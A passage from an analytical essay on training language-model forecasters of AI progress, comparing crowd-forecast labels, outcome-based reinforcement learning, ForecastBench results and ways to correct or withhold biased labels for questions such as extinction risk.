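The 15-point limit guards against overconfidence. Once the outcome is known, the most extreme answer on the right side always looks best, even if the earlier evidence didn't justify it. But the limit also restricts how much of the crowd's error can be corrected, and the averaging in the last step halves the correction that remains. For a crowd forecast of 10%, the highest possible training target is 25% before averaging and 17.5% after.

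Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed these tests, and Halawi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000. Including the trained model improved their system's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, while the crowd scored 0.149. A weighted average of four parts crowd and one part system scored best, at 0.146. Staying close to the crowd therefore worked well on these questions, which took an average of 42 days to resolve, but it would hurt accuracy on a subject where the crowd was far off.

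Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used the crowd forecast as the entire training target. Levy trained small language models to match the current prices of the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, without waiting for outcomes.

The reason was noise. Levy tested its effect with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for getting close to the answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a probability and replaced it with a random draw of 0 or 100, so an answer of 30 became 100 in 30% of cases. In one run with these random targets, the model learned almost as if it had seen the real answers. In a second run, the result was closer to that of a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. Learning from single outcomes can evidently depend a lot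 on luck when there are few of them.

Levy also graded the models against market prices, so the crowd supplied both the training labels and the answer key. By this measure, a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measure was cross-entropy, for which lower is better:

$$H = -\left[m \ln q + (1-m)\ln(1-q)\right]$$

Suppose the market price *m* gives an AI milestone a 10% chance when the true chance is 60%. A model whose forecast *q* is 10% scores 0.33, while one that correctly forecasts 60% scores 0.88. Lower scores are better, so a researcher using this test would reject the more accurate model.

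### Training on outcomes alone

A group at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, has published three studies that use outcomes as the only targets. In the first, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had a model make two different forecasts for each question, then trained it to prefer the reasoning behind whichever forecast was closer to the outcome.

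The second study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), rewarded each forecast directly according to its Brier score. The third, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), generated questions automatically from news articles and used a separate language model to settle them by reading later news.

| Study | Model | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after |
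|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Can Teach Themselves* | Phi-4 14B | 2,300 from Polymarket | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| *LLMs Can Teach Themselves* | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2,300 from Polymarket | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |

Ranking Phi-4's pairs of forecasts at random in the first study still improved its score to 0.214, about a third of the full gain, so not all of the improvement came from outcomes. DeepSeek-R1 didn't improve with random rankings. In the second study, Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the same questions as the trained model, which was still well behind the crowd after outcome training.

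In 2026, researchers began to train models to find evidence as well as weigh it. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web and consult economic data before answering, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. They hid the market price from the model and rewarded it according to its Brier score on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The trained model scored 0.254 on new questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost.

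That result is less impressive than it sounds, because answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues had chosen ones on which the crowd was undecided, but the market price still scored about 0.19. Training clearly improved the model's calibration, reducing its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model that can search to forecast each event on an average of about four dates before it resolved, and scored each forecast against the eventual outcome. The model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher than the others because many of the questions have more than two possible answers. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680.

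Forecasting the same question on several dates would help with an underpredicted AI milestone, because training would penalize low forecasts made months before the event as well as those made just before it. However, the four forecasts would not be independent evidence, because they share one outcome.

### What each method does with an underpredicted AI question

Suppose again that the crowd gives an AI milestone a 10% chance and the true chance is 60%. The training target depends on the method and on whether the milestone is reached.

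| Method | Target if it happens | Target if it doesn't | Average target | Target while unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of crowd and outcome (Zou and colleagues) | 55% | 5% | 35% | 10%, as they suggested |
| Selected answers (Halawi and colleagues) | 10% to 17.5% | 5% to 10% | Below 15% | None |
| Market price (Levy) | Not used | Not used | 10% | 10% |
| Outcome alone (Turtel and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 60% | None |

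Of the methods here, only outcome training has targets that are correct on average, but it provides no training signal on questions that stay open. *Future-as-Label* used questions that resolved within days or weeks, and Afifi and colleagues' forecasts were for 7 to 90 days ahead. If a model learned low forecasts of long-range AI progress from its pretraining text, such training would not directly correct them.

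Outcome training can also introduce an error of its own. Ye and colleagues and the second Lightning Rod study both used variants of GRPO, a method in which a model makes several forecasts for each question. Training reinforces the forecasts that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores within the group, which seems harmless but changes the probability that the model learns. According to Ye and colleagues' analysis, for a yes-or-no question with a true chance *q*, the model is pulled toward

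$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}$$

when the groups are large. Here σ₁ is the spread of the scores if the event happens, and σ₀ is the spread if it doesn't.

Suppose a model has picked up the crowd's view of an AI milestone, so its forecasts all lie close to 10%, while the true chance is 40%. With Brier scores, small differences between forecasts near 10% matter nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so σ₁ is nine times σ₀. The formula then gives

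$$\tilde q = \frac{0.4/9}{0.4/9 + 0.6} \approx 0.07$$

The model's forecast would fall from 10% toward 7%, even though the outcomes used to train it were unbiased. Ye and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the division. In the second Lightning Rod study, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without the division. (Neither figure includes the study's other safeguards.)

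Crowd forecasts can also influence training on outcomes when they are used to select the questions. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, to exclude those the crowd had effectively settled. But the XPT's superforecasters gave three of the four AI results less than a 10% chance. If a market had been equally skeptical, this filter would have removed those three, and the model could not have learned from the crowd's worst mistakes.

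### Reading the crowd's answer

A system can also copy the crowd's error without training on its forecasts, by reading the market price before it answers. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the price, all moved toward the crowd's forecast and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the commercial models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any improvement the researchers got from training.

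Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found something similar with a more elaborate system, which searched the web step by step and kept a written summary of the evidence for and against each answer. Giving the system the market price substantially improved its forecasts. On market questions, a baseline that used no language model and just submitted the price scored 81.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Murphy's system scored 2.3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

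This makes sense if the aim is to answer ordinary questions well, but it means that training an oracle on outcomes is not enough to keep out the crowd's error. If an AI milestone trades at 10% on a prediction market and the system reads that price, it will probably answer close to 10% however it was trained.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has two kinds of questions. Templates automatically generate dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. An example is whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than it is today. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket and are often about one-off events.

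In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

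A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not detect a difference, but that does not establish that the accuracy was equal. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better, and noted that it had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024.

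If the result holds up, it is another case of AI progress arriving earlier than forecast. LEAP had asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median forecasts, published in February 2026, were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to doubt ForecastBench, but some of its objections are strong. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the parity claim, points out that AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions, so comparing their scores depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. On many questions, access to data also helps more than judgment. And because new systems enter every two weeks, one may eventually outscore the superforecasters by luck.

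Metaculus' own comparisons were less favorable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, describes a Metaculus chart on which the best general-purpose models had nearly caught up with the site's crowd by May but were still far behind its professional forecasters. The chart left out systems built for forecasting, which Metaculus had found to be about nine months ahead of general-purpose models. Adjusting for that lead, the post put the best AI at about 31 points on Metaculus' scale and the professionals at 36. In a recent Metaculus tournament with about 50 questions, people took the first two places and an AI system came third.

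### What the systems add to the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed more than 423,000 resolved market forecasts to test whether any entry had improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

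The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Each beat the price when considered alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that this is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. If so, both probably contain a little information that the market price doesn't. On ForecastBench's 100-point scale, copying the price would score 70.9, the superforecasters' median scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

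The institute also ran its own baseline models with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 points for answering 50% to every question. With the price, their median score was 68.1, still lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly. Most of these models' apparent forecasting ability therefore came from the crowd.

The superforecasters also had the market price, and some relied on it. One wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". So when language models match superforecasters on market questions, both have started from the same human forecast.

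Unlike Levy's test, these scores measure forecasts against outcomes. They compare each forecaster's squared error with the market's on the same question, so a system that corrected the crowd's forecasts on AI would gain points. How noticeable the gain would be depends on the number of AI questions.

### Why parity says little about AI progress

A system could be badly wrong about AI progress and still rank near the top of ForecastBench. Suppose 10 of the 500 questions in a round are about AI progress, and the system's forecast is 50 percentage points too low on each. This adds 0.25 to its expected Brier score on those ten questions but only 0.005 to its average over the round. The gap in Brier score between the public's median forecast and the superforecasters' was 0.02 to 0.025, four to five times as large.

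Superforecasters are also a poor standard for forecasting AI progress. A system that matched them on every kind of question would have given the XPT's four AI results an average probability of 9.7%. A system would have to disagree with them about AI to do better, and an overall ranking does not show whether it does.

The published results by subject are too broad to settle this. Halawi and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.143 on science and technology, compared with the crowd's 0.114, but that category covers far more than AI. Zou and colleagues found that science and technology was the hardest category for their models, though not for people. In Afifi and colleagues' training data, the 26% of questions outside politics and finance included AI and technology along with weather and all other subjects.

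More generally, good results on familiar questions don't guarantee good results on unfamiliar ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration under "distribution shift", when new data differ from the training data, as a problem for future work. Forecasts of AI progress are an example, since the next few years may not resemble the past.

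Astral Codex Ten asked two forecasting systems a long-range question about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical monitoring of data centers. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, concluded that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He pointed out that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. His argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if he had made it before seeing the forecasts.

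None of these results isolates bias inherited from human forecasters. A system's low forecast could come from crowd forecasts in its training data, a market price in its input, or its own inference from the evidence. To separate these causes, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same resolved AI questions, one with crowd forecasts as targets and the other with outcomes. Both would then forecast later AI milestones without access to market prices.

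Even that test would miss some of the effect, because beliefs about AI also influence forecasts on other subjects. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%, with the explanation that halving colds in 14 years "without transformative AI acceleration" would be extraordinarily hard. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

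Suppose the chance is 5% without such an acceleration and 40% with it. A forecaster who gives the acceleration a 5% chance will answer about 7%, and one who gives it a 40% chance will answer 19%. The three forecasts may agree because all three are right about medicine, or because all three are based on the assumption that AI will progress slowly.

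## Whether biased forecast labels can be corrected or replaced

A developer who knew how wrong a set of forecasts was could correct them before training on them. The table lists the errors of the main groups that have forecast AI progress, with one forecast about green technology for comparison.

| Forecasters | Question | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Four benchmark scores in June 2022 | MATH, MMLU and video recognition too low by 37.6, 10.4 and 2.3 points; altered images too high by 3.8 |
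| Hypermind, 2022 | MATH and MMLU in June 2023 | Too low by 5.5 and 13.9 points |
| Metaculus, 2022 | MATH and MMLU in June 2023 | MATH too high by 4.4 points; MMLU too low by about 3.4 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Three benchmark scores | All too low; they gave the results a 7% to 20% chance |
| XPT experts, 2022 | The same three scores | All too low; they gave the results a 21% to 44% chance |
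| Both XPT groups, 2022 | CO₂ captured from the air in 2024 | 32 and 60 times too high |
| Biology experts and superforecasters, 2024–25 | When AI would match top virologists on a test | Mostly more than five years too late |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25 | Five benchmark scores at the end of 2025 | Four too low, by up to 20 points; one too high by 7.1 |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25 | Revenue of three AI companies | Too low by about half |
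| Economists and machine learning experts, 2025 | Programmers' working time with AI | Expected a cut of almost 40%; it rose 19% |
| Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, 2025 | Novices' success in a laboratory with AI | Expected 27%; the result was 5.2% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | Gave it 10%; AI had done so by November 2026 |

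### How regular the error is

Of the 19 median forecasts of benchmark scores in the table, 16 were too low. They are far from independent, because several crowds forecast the same benchmarks and a single model like Minerva could exceed all of their forecasts. Still, the errors on benchmarks were fairly consistent in direction.

The size of the bias varies between benchmarks, so a fixed correction can make forecasts worse. Hypermind's first forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low by an average of 24 percentage points. If a developer had then added 24 points to every benchmark forecast, the AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath would have risen from 40% to 64%, when the result was 40.7%. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have risen to 112%, above the maximum possible score.

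Forecasters instead overestimated the results of the two trials that measured what people achieve with AI. But they underestimated revenue, which also depends on people finding AI useful, so the errors don't divide cleanly between what AI can do and what people achieve with it. A question about catastrophe in 2100 depends both on what AI will be able to do and on what people will do with it, so the table doesn't show whether that question's label is likely to be too low or too high.

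### Shifting the odds

The usual way to correct biased probabilities is recalibration. A developer collects resolved forecasts, checks how often events forecast at, for example, 10% happened, and replaces later 10% forecasts with that frequency.

Suppose that AI events given a 10% chance turn out to happen half the time. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, so the correction multiplies the odds by 9. Applied to any forecast *p*, it gives

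$$p' = \frac{9p}{1+8p}$$

| Question | Superforecasters | After the shift | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Nick Bostrom affirm by 2030 that AGI exists? | 1% | 8.3% | 9% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% | 3.3% | 3% |

The corrected forecasts are very close to the experts' forecasts, but this doesn't show that the correction is right, because the factor of 9 is an assumption. If events given 10% had happened 30% of the time, the factor would be about 3.9, and the corrected forecasts would be 3.8% and 1.4%. Neither question has resolved, so we also don't know whether the experts' forecasts are accurate.

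Estimating the factor from real data would take many questions. If five of ten unrelated events happened after forecasters had given each a 10% chance, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency would be 19% to 81%. The factor could then be between 2 and 39, and the corrected label for extinction between 0.8% and 13%. With ten AI questions, the developer's estimate would be even less certain, because their outcomes tend to go the same way.

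A factor estimated from benchmarks may also be wrong for other questions. Applying the factor of 9 to the laboratory trial would raise the forecast success rate with AI from 27% to 77%, even further from the actual 5.2%. A correction fitted to the trial would instead divide the odds by about 7, which would lower the superforecasters' 1% forecast for AGI to 0.15%.

*A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) proves that if forecasts obey the laws of probability both before and after a correction, the correction can't depend only on the number the forecaster gives. If a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive within the next ten decades and gives each decade a 10% chance, raising every 10% to 50% would make the chances add up to 500%. Because such a correction changes every 10% in the same way, the total stays at 100% only if each 10% is left alone. A similar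 argument applies to other probabilities.

The proof doesn't rule out corrections that also depend on what the event is. Someone who overestimates the chance of rain could lower an 80% forecast to 70%, which raises the chance of a dry day from 20% to 30%. For AGI, a developer could apply the same multiplier to the odds that it has arrived by each date. In the example, the first decade's chance would rise to 50%, and the chance of arrival by the end of the second decade would rise from 20% to 69%. That leaves 19% for the second decade, and the total for all ten decades would still be 100%.

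This requires someone to decide, for every question, which answer means faster progress. That is easy for a benchmark score but much harder for extinction, where forecasters disagree about more than the speed of progress.

Recalibration works where similar events keep happening. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, used it to improve the accuracy of a wide variety of influenza forecasters, and each year's flu season provides new data to learn from. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, extended the method from yes-or-no forecasts to whole probability distributions, the form most benchmark forecasts take, and illustrated it with a quarterly survey of professional forecasters.

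A correction for bias has to be used under conditions like those it was learned from. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of quizzes in which people state how confident they are in each answer. People tend to be overconfident on hard quizzes and underconfident on easy ones, possibly because they start out expecting medium difficulty. A correction learned from one kind of quiz would therefore make confidence on the other kind less accurate. Kadane and Fischhoff would rather help people make better forecasts, mainly through prompt and clear feedback, which a question about 2100 can't provide.

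### Estimating the error without outcomes

Machine learning researchers often have to train models on labels of which some are wrong. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted methods from that work to score forecasters against an unreliable stand-in for the truth. The stand-in *z* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has two error rates: *e*₀ is the chance that it is 1 when the event doesn't happen, and *e*₁ is the chance that it is 0 when the event does. With squared error, their method amounts to replacing *z* with the corrected label

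$$\hat o = \frac{z-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

Suppose a panel's forecast counts as a yes if it is above 50%. The panel forecasts yes for 20% of the AI milestones that happen and 5% of those that don't. If the true chance of each milestone is 60%, the panel will forecast yes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 14% of the time. Correcting the labels for these two error rates gives an average of (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.2 − 0.05) = 0.6, which is the true chance.

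This correction is guaranteed to work if the error rates are right, unlike shifting the odds by a guessed amount. But each corrected label is either 6.33 or −0.33, which makes the labels so noisy that a developer would need about 22 times as many of them as real outcomes to get an equally precise average. The average is also very sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. If the panel misses 70% of milestones instead of the assumed 80%, the corrected labels average 100%.

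Researchers can measure the error rates by checking past forecasts against outcomes. Liu and Chen also showed how to estimate them without outcomes, from the panel's answers and one fact about how common yes and no are overall. On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores came close to the participants' true average Brier scores. *Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a project that forecasts whether scientific findings will replicate, proposes using such scores to give better forecasters more weight.

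Estimating error rates this way assumes that forecasters' mistakes are independent once the outcome is given. Suppose three forecasters each have a 40% chance of missing a milestone that will happen. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time. But if they all rely on the same wrong belief, they miss it together 40% of the time. The method would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it can't correct the error they share.

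It also assumes that a forecaster's error rates are the same on every question. This assumption is false for a panel that forecasts elections well but AI badly, unless the developer estimates the error rates for AI separately.

### Choosing forecasters by their record on AI

A developer could use forecasts only from people who have predicted AI progress well, instead of correcting everyone's forecasts. Forecasters disagree enough to make this worthwhile. The median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 33% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, while the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like this and examine their views on other topics.

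In an early example of selecting forecasters by accuracy, Parry and colleagues ranked their 77 forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel. After everyone had learned the trial's results, the medians fell to 0.10% for the top 15 and 0.2% for the full panel.

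Selecting people by their accuracy on the trial therefore lowers the risk label by nearly half. Selecting those who expected AI to match virologists on a test sooner could well raise it, because the experts surveyed about that test thought such a result would make an epidemic five times as likely. Both criteria are reasonable measures of skill at forecasting AI in biology, but a developer would have to choose between them without knowing which better predicts skill at estimating the risk.

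Skill at forecasting technology may not extend to its social effects either. Nardo compares the predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with what happened. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, then models that write out their reasoning, then agents. He also expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, which mostly didn't happen. Estimating AI risk requires both kinds of forecast, because the risk depends on how governments and the public react as well as on the technology.

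When disasters are rare, the worse forecaster can have the better track record for decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) considers a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Someone who forecasts 0% every year has a better record than someone who forecasts 2% until the catastrophe occurs, which takes 50 years on average. Even after one catastrophe in 50 years, their average Brier scores barely differ, at 0.0196 for the 2% forecaster and 0.0200 for the 0% forecaster.

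According to the same article, groups of excellent short-range forecasters can disagree about AI depending on who selected them. The forecasting group Samotsvety was relatively confident that AI would bring major change, while the superforecasters in the XPT were more doubtful.

Choosing forecasters by their record on AI is probably an improvement for predicting benchmark scores in the next year or two, although a short record may mostly favor people who always expect fast progress. The XPT does not support choosing forecasters this way for questions about extinction, though LEAP's planned comparison, which is limited to accuracy on AI, would be a better test.

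### Replacing early forecasts with later ones

A developer can also update the labels as forecasters learn more. Lee and colleagues consider later forecasts usable as labels if they are close to unbiased, which they suggest checking with past data. They would extend the method to questions without clear resolution criteria, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. A model could answer with today's information, and its answer would become the label for a forecast from an earlier date. However, a labeling model that had learned from biased forecasts would pass on its own mistakes.

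The record on AI supports this remedy well over short periods. The XPT's superforecasters greatly improved their MATH forecast within months, after Minerva, and benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much closer than those for 2022. Todd describes the same change in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of that year he had stopped, and his forecasts became more accurate.

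Later forecasts can be too high instead of too low. Todd expected AI companies' annualized revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 but now thinks this may have been too optimistic.

Questions about 2100 will benefit much less, because watching AI progress reveals little about its eventual consequences. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Suppose AGI arrives by then and they raise their estimate to 1%. If the true risk were 5%, their error would shrink only from about 4.8 percentage points to 4. If the true risk were 1%, the error would disappear, but nobody could tell which case was true.

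Forecasters may take a long time to correct even the part of the bias that they can. In LEAP's 2026 survey, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance that this question will be settled by 2039, and by then developers will have long since replaced the oracles they are training now.

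### Extending trends

A trend line doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether AI is overhyped, so it is a useful check on human labels. Some of the forecasters who underpredicted Cybench scores, for example, had ignored the existing trend.

A single benchmark is poor for tracking long-term AI progress because AI systems soon get nearly every question right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

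Trend extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. In a test of forecasts made from data up to October 2024, every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, a type that had only just appeared at the cutoff. A curve fitted to past progress can allow for a new method like this only if that progress included similar ones. The same paper also notes that AI may begin to speed up AI research, in which case progress would outpace the old trend.

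Extrapolating from trends also takes a lot of judgment. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% in December 2024, and a year later the record was 40.7%. A forecaster could reasonably assume that the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor each year, but the forecast for September 2026 would still depend heavily on the starting point chosen for the trend.

| Score used for December 2024 | Forecast for September 2026 |
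|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 91% |
| 24% (after o3) | 55% |

The actual score was 94%, according to Todd, so starting from 2% gave a very good forecast. But at the end of 2025, someone could have argued just as well for starting from 24% because it was the more recent figure.

Extrapolating a trend requires a series of past measurements. Epoch AI suspects that forecasts of AI's real-world effects were worse than benchmark forecasts partly because forecasters didn't have as much good data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more. More data would help with forecasts of revenue, jobs and perhaps accidents. Human extinction has no past measurements to extrapolate from, so a trend can at most supply one input to an estimate of its risk, such as how capable AI will be in 2030.

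### Training only on short-range outcomes

The next option is to drop human labels, train on questions that resolve soon, and hope that the model's skill carries over to questions that take longer to resolve. The training itself works. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Small models trained on past results matched or beat frontier models. The paper covered only language processing and did not show that the predictions help anyone choose research ideas.

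Predicting which of two ideas will score higher is also different from predicting the pace of progress. A model that underpredicts both scores by 20 points can still rank the ideas correctly every time. An oracle could therefore become excellent at such comparisons while keeping all of the error its forecasters share.

AI forecasters' record gives more direct evidence about whether general skill carries over. On ordinary questions, they have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters for Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

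*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, finds that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one within months. The long run of errors in the same direction is hard to dismiss, though Alexander acknowledges that some forecasting experts don't think there is a problem.

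The AI systems may have learned their low estimates from human forecasts or market prices, so this still doesn't isolate the effect of training on outcomes.

Alexander also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. Much of AI safety consists of such questions, including how likely a disaster is if a company releases a particular model. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

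The institute is now studying this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, change one decision, and see how the results differ. This answers questions about what a different choice would have caused, which never resolve in real life because nobody can observe the outcomes of both choices. Training on these answers might teach an oracle to reason about cause and effect, though a strategy game contains no information about how dangerous AI is.

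Outcomes can also bias a model if they all come from an unusual period. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic forecasts during a boom may do badly in a downturn. Likewise, a model trained on AI outcomes from 2023 to 2026, when progress was rapid, would probably forecast too much progress if the pace slowed.

### Leaving questions unlabeled

The most cautious option is to leave labels for questions like extinction by 2100 out of training, and to have the oracle report that its training is unreliable for such questions. This avoids presenting one panel's opinion as fact.

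The argument for keeping the biased labels is that even a poor forecast contains information. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 3% and the label is 0.38%. Learning that label would add about 0.0007 to a model's expected Brier score. An uninformed model that answered 50% would add 0.22, over 300 times as much. In general, a biased forecast scores better than an answer of 50% if it is closer to the true chance. The superforecasters' extinction estimate is almost certainly closer, but a 10% forecast for a milestone with a true chance of 60% is not. For much the same reason, Lee and colleagues prefer market forecasts when similar events are rare.

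Squared error understates the harm of the low label. A regulator who would block any AI system with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction would approve a system if the forecast were 0.38% and block it if the forecast were 3%. For that decision, an oracle that declined to give a number might be safer than one that was confidently wrong.

Even if developers leave out the label, the many published forecasts in the oracle's training data and its training on related questions will influence its answer. Unless developers train it to recognize that the label is missing, it may still give the superforecasters' estimate, but without citing the source readers would need to judge it.

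A developer could test such warnings by hiding all the outcomes for one subject, training the oracle on everything else, and checking whether it reports low confidence on the hidden subject. If it does, it might also report low confidence on questions about 2100. But those questions differ from resolved ones in more than their subject, and no test can confirm that the oracle's confidence on them is low enough.

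The oracle could include the warning with the forecasts. Asked about extinction, it could report that superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance in 2022 and AI experts 3%, that both groups had underestimated AI's benchmark scores, and that no comparable question has resolved. This is close to how Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to treat human statements, as claims with a source rather than as facts. Such an answer would be honest, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the two groups for people who built the oracle to do that.
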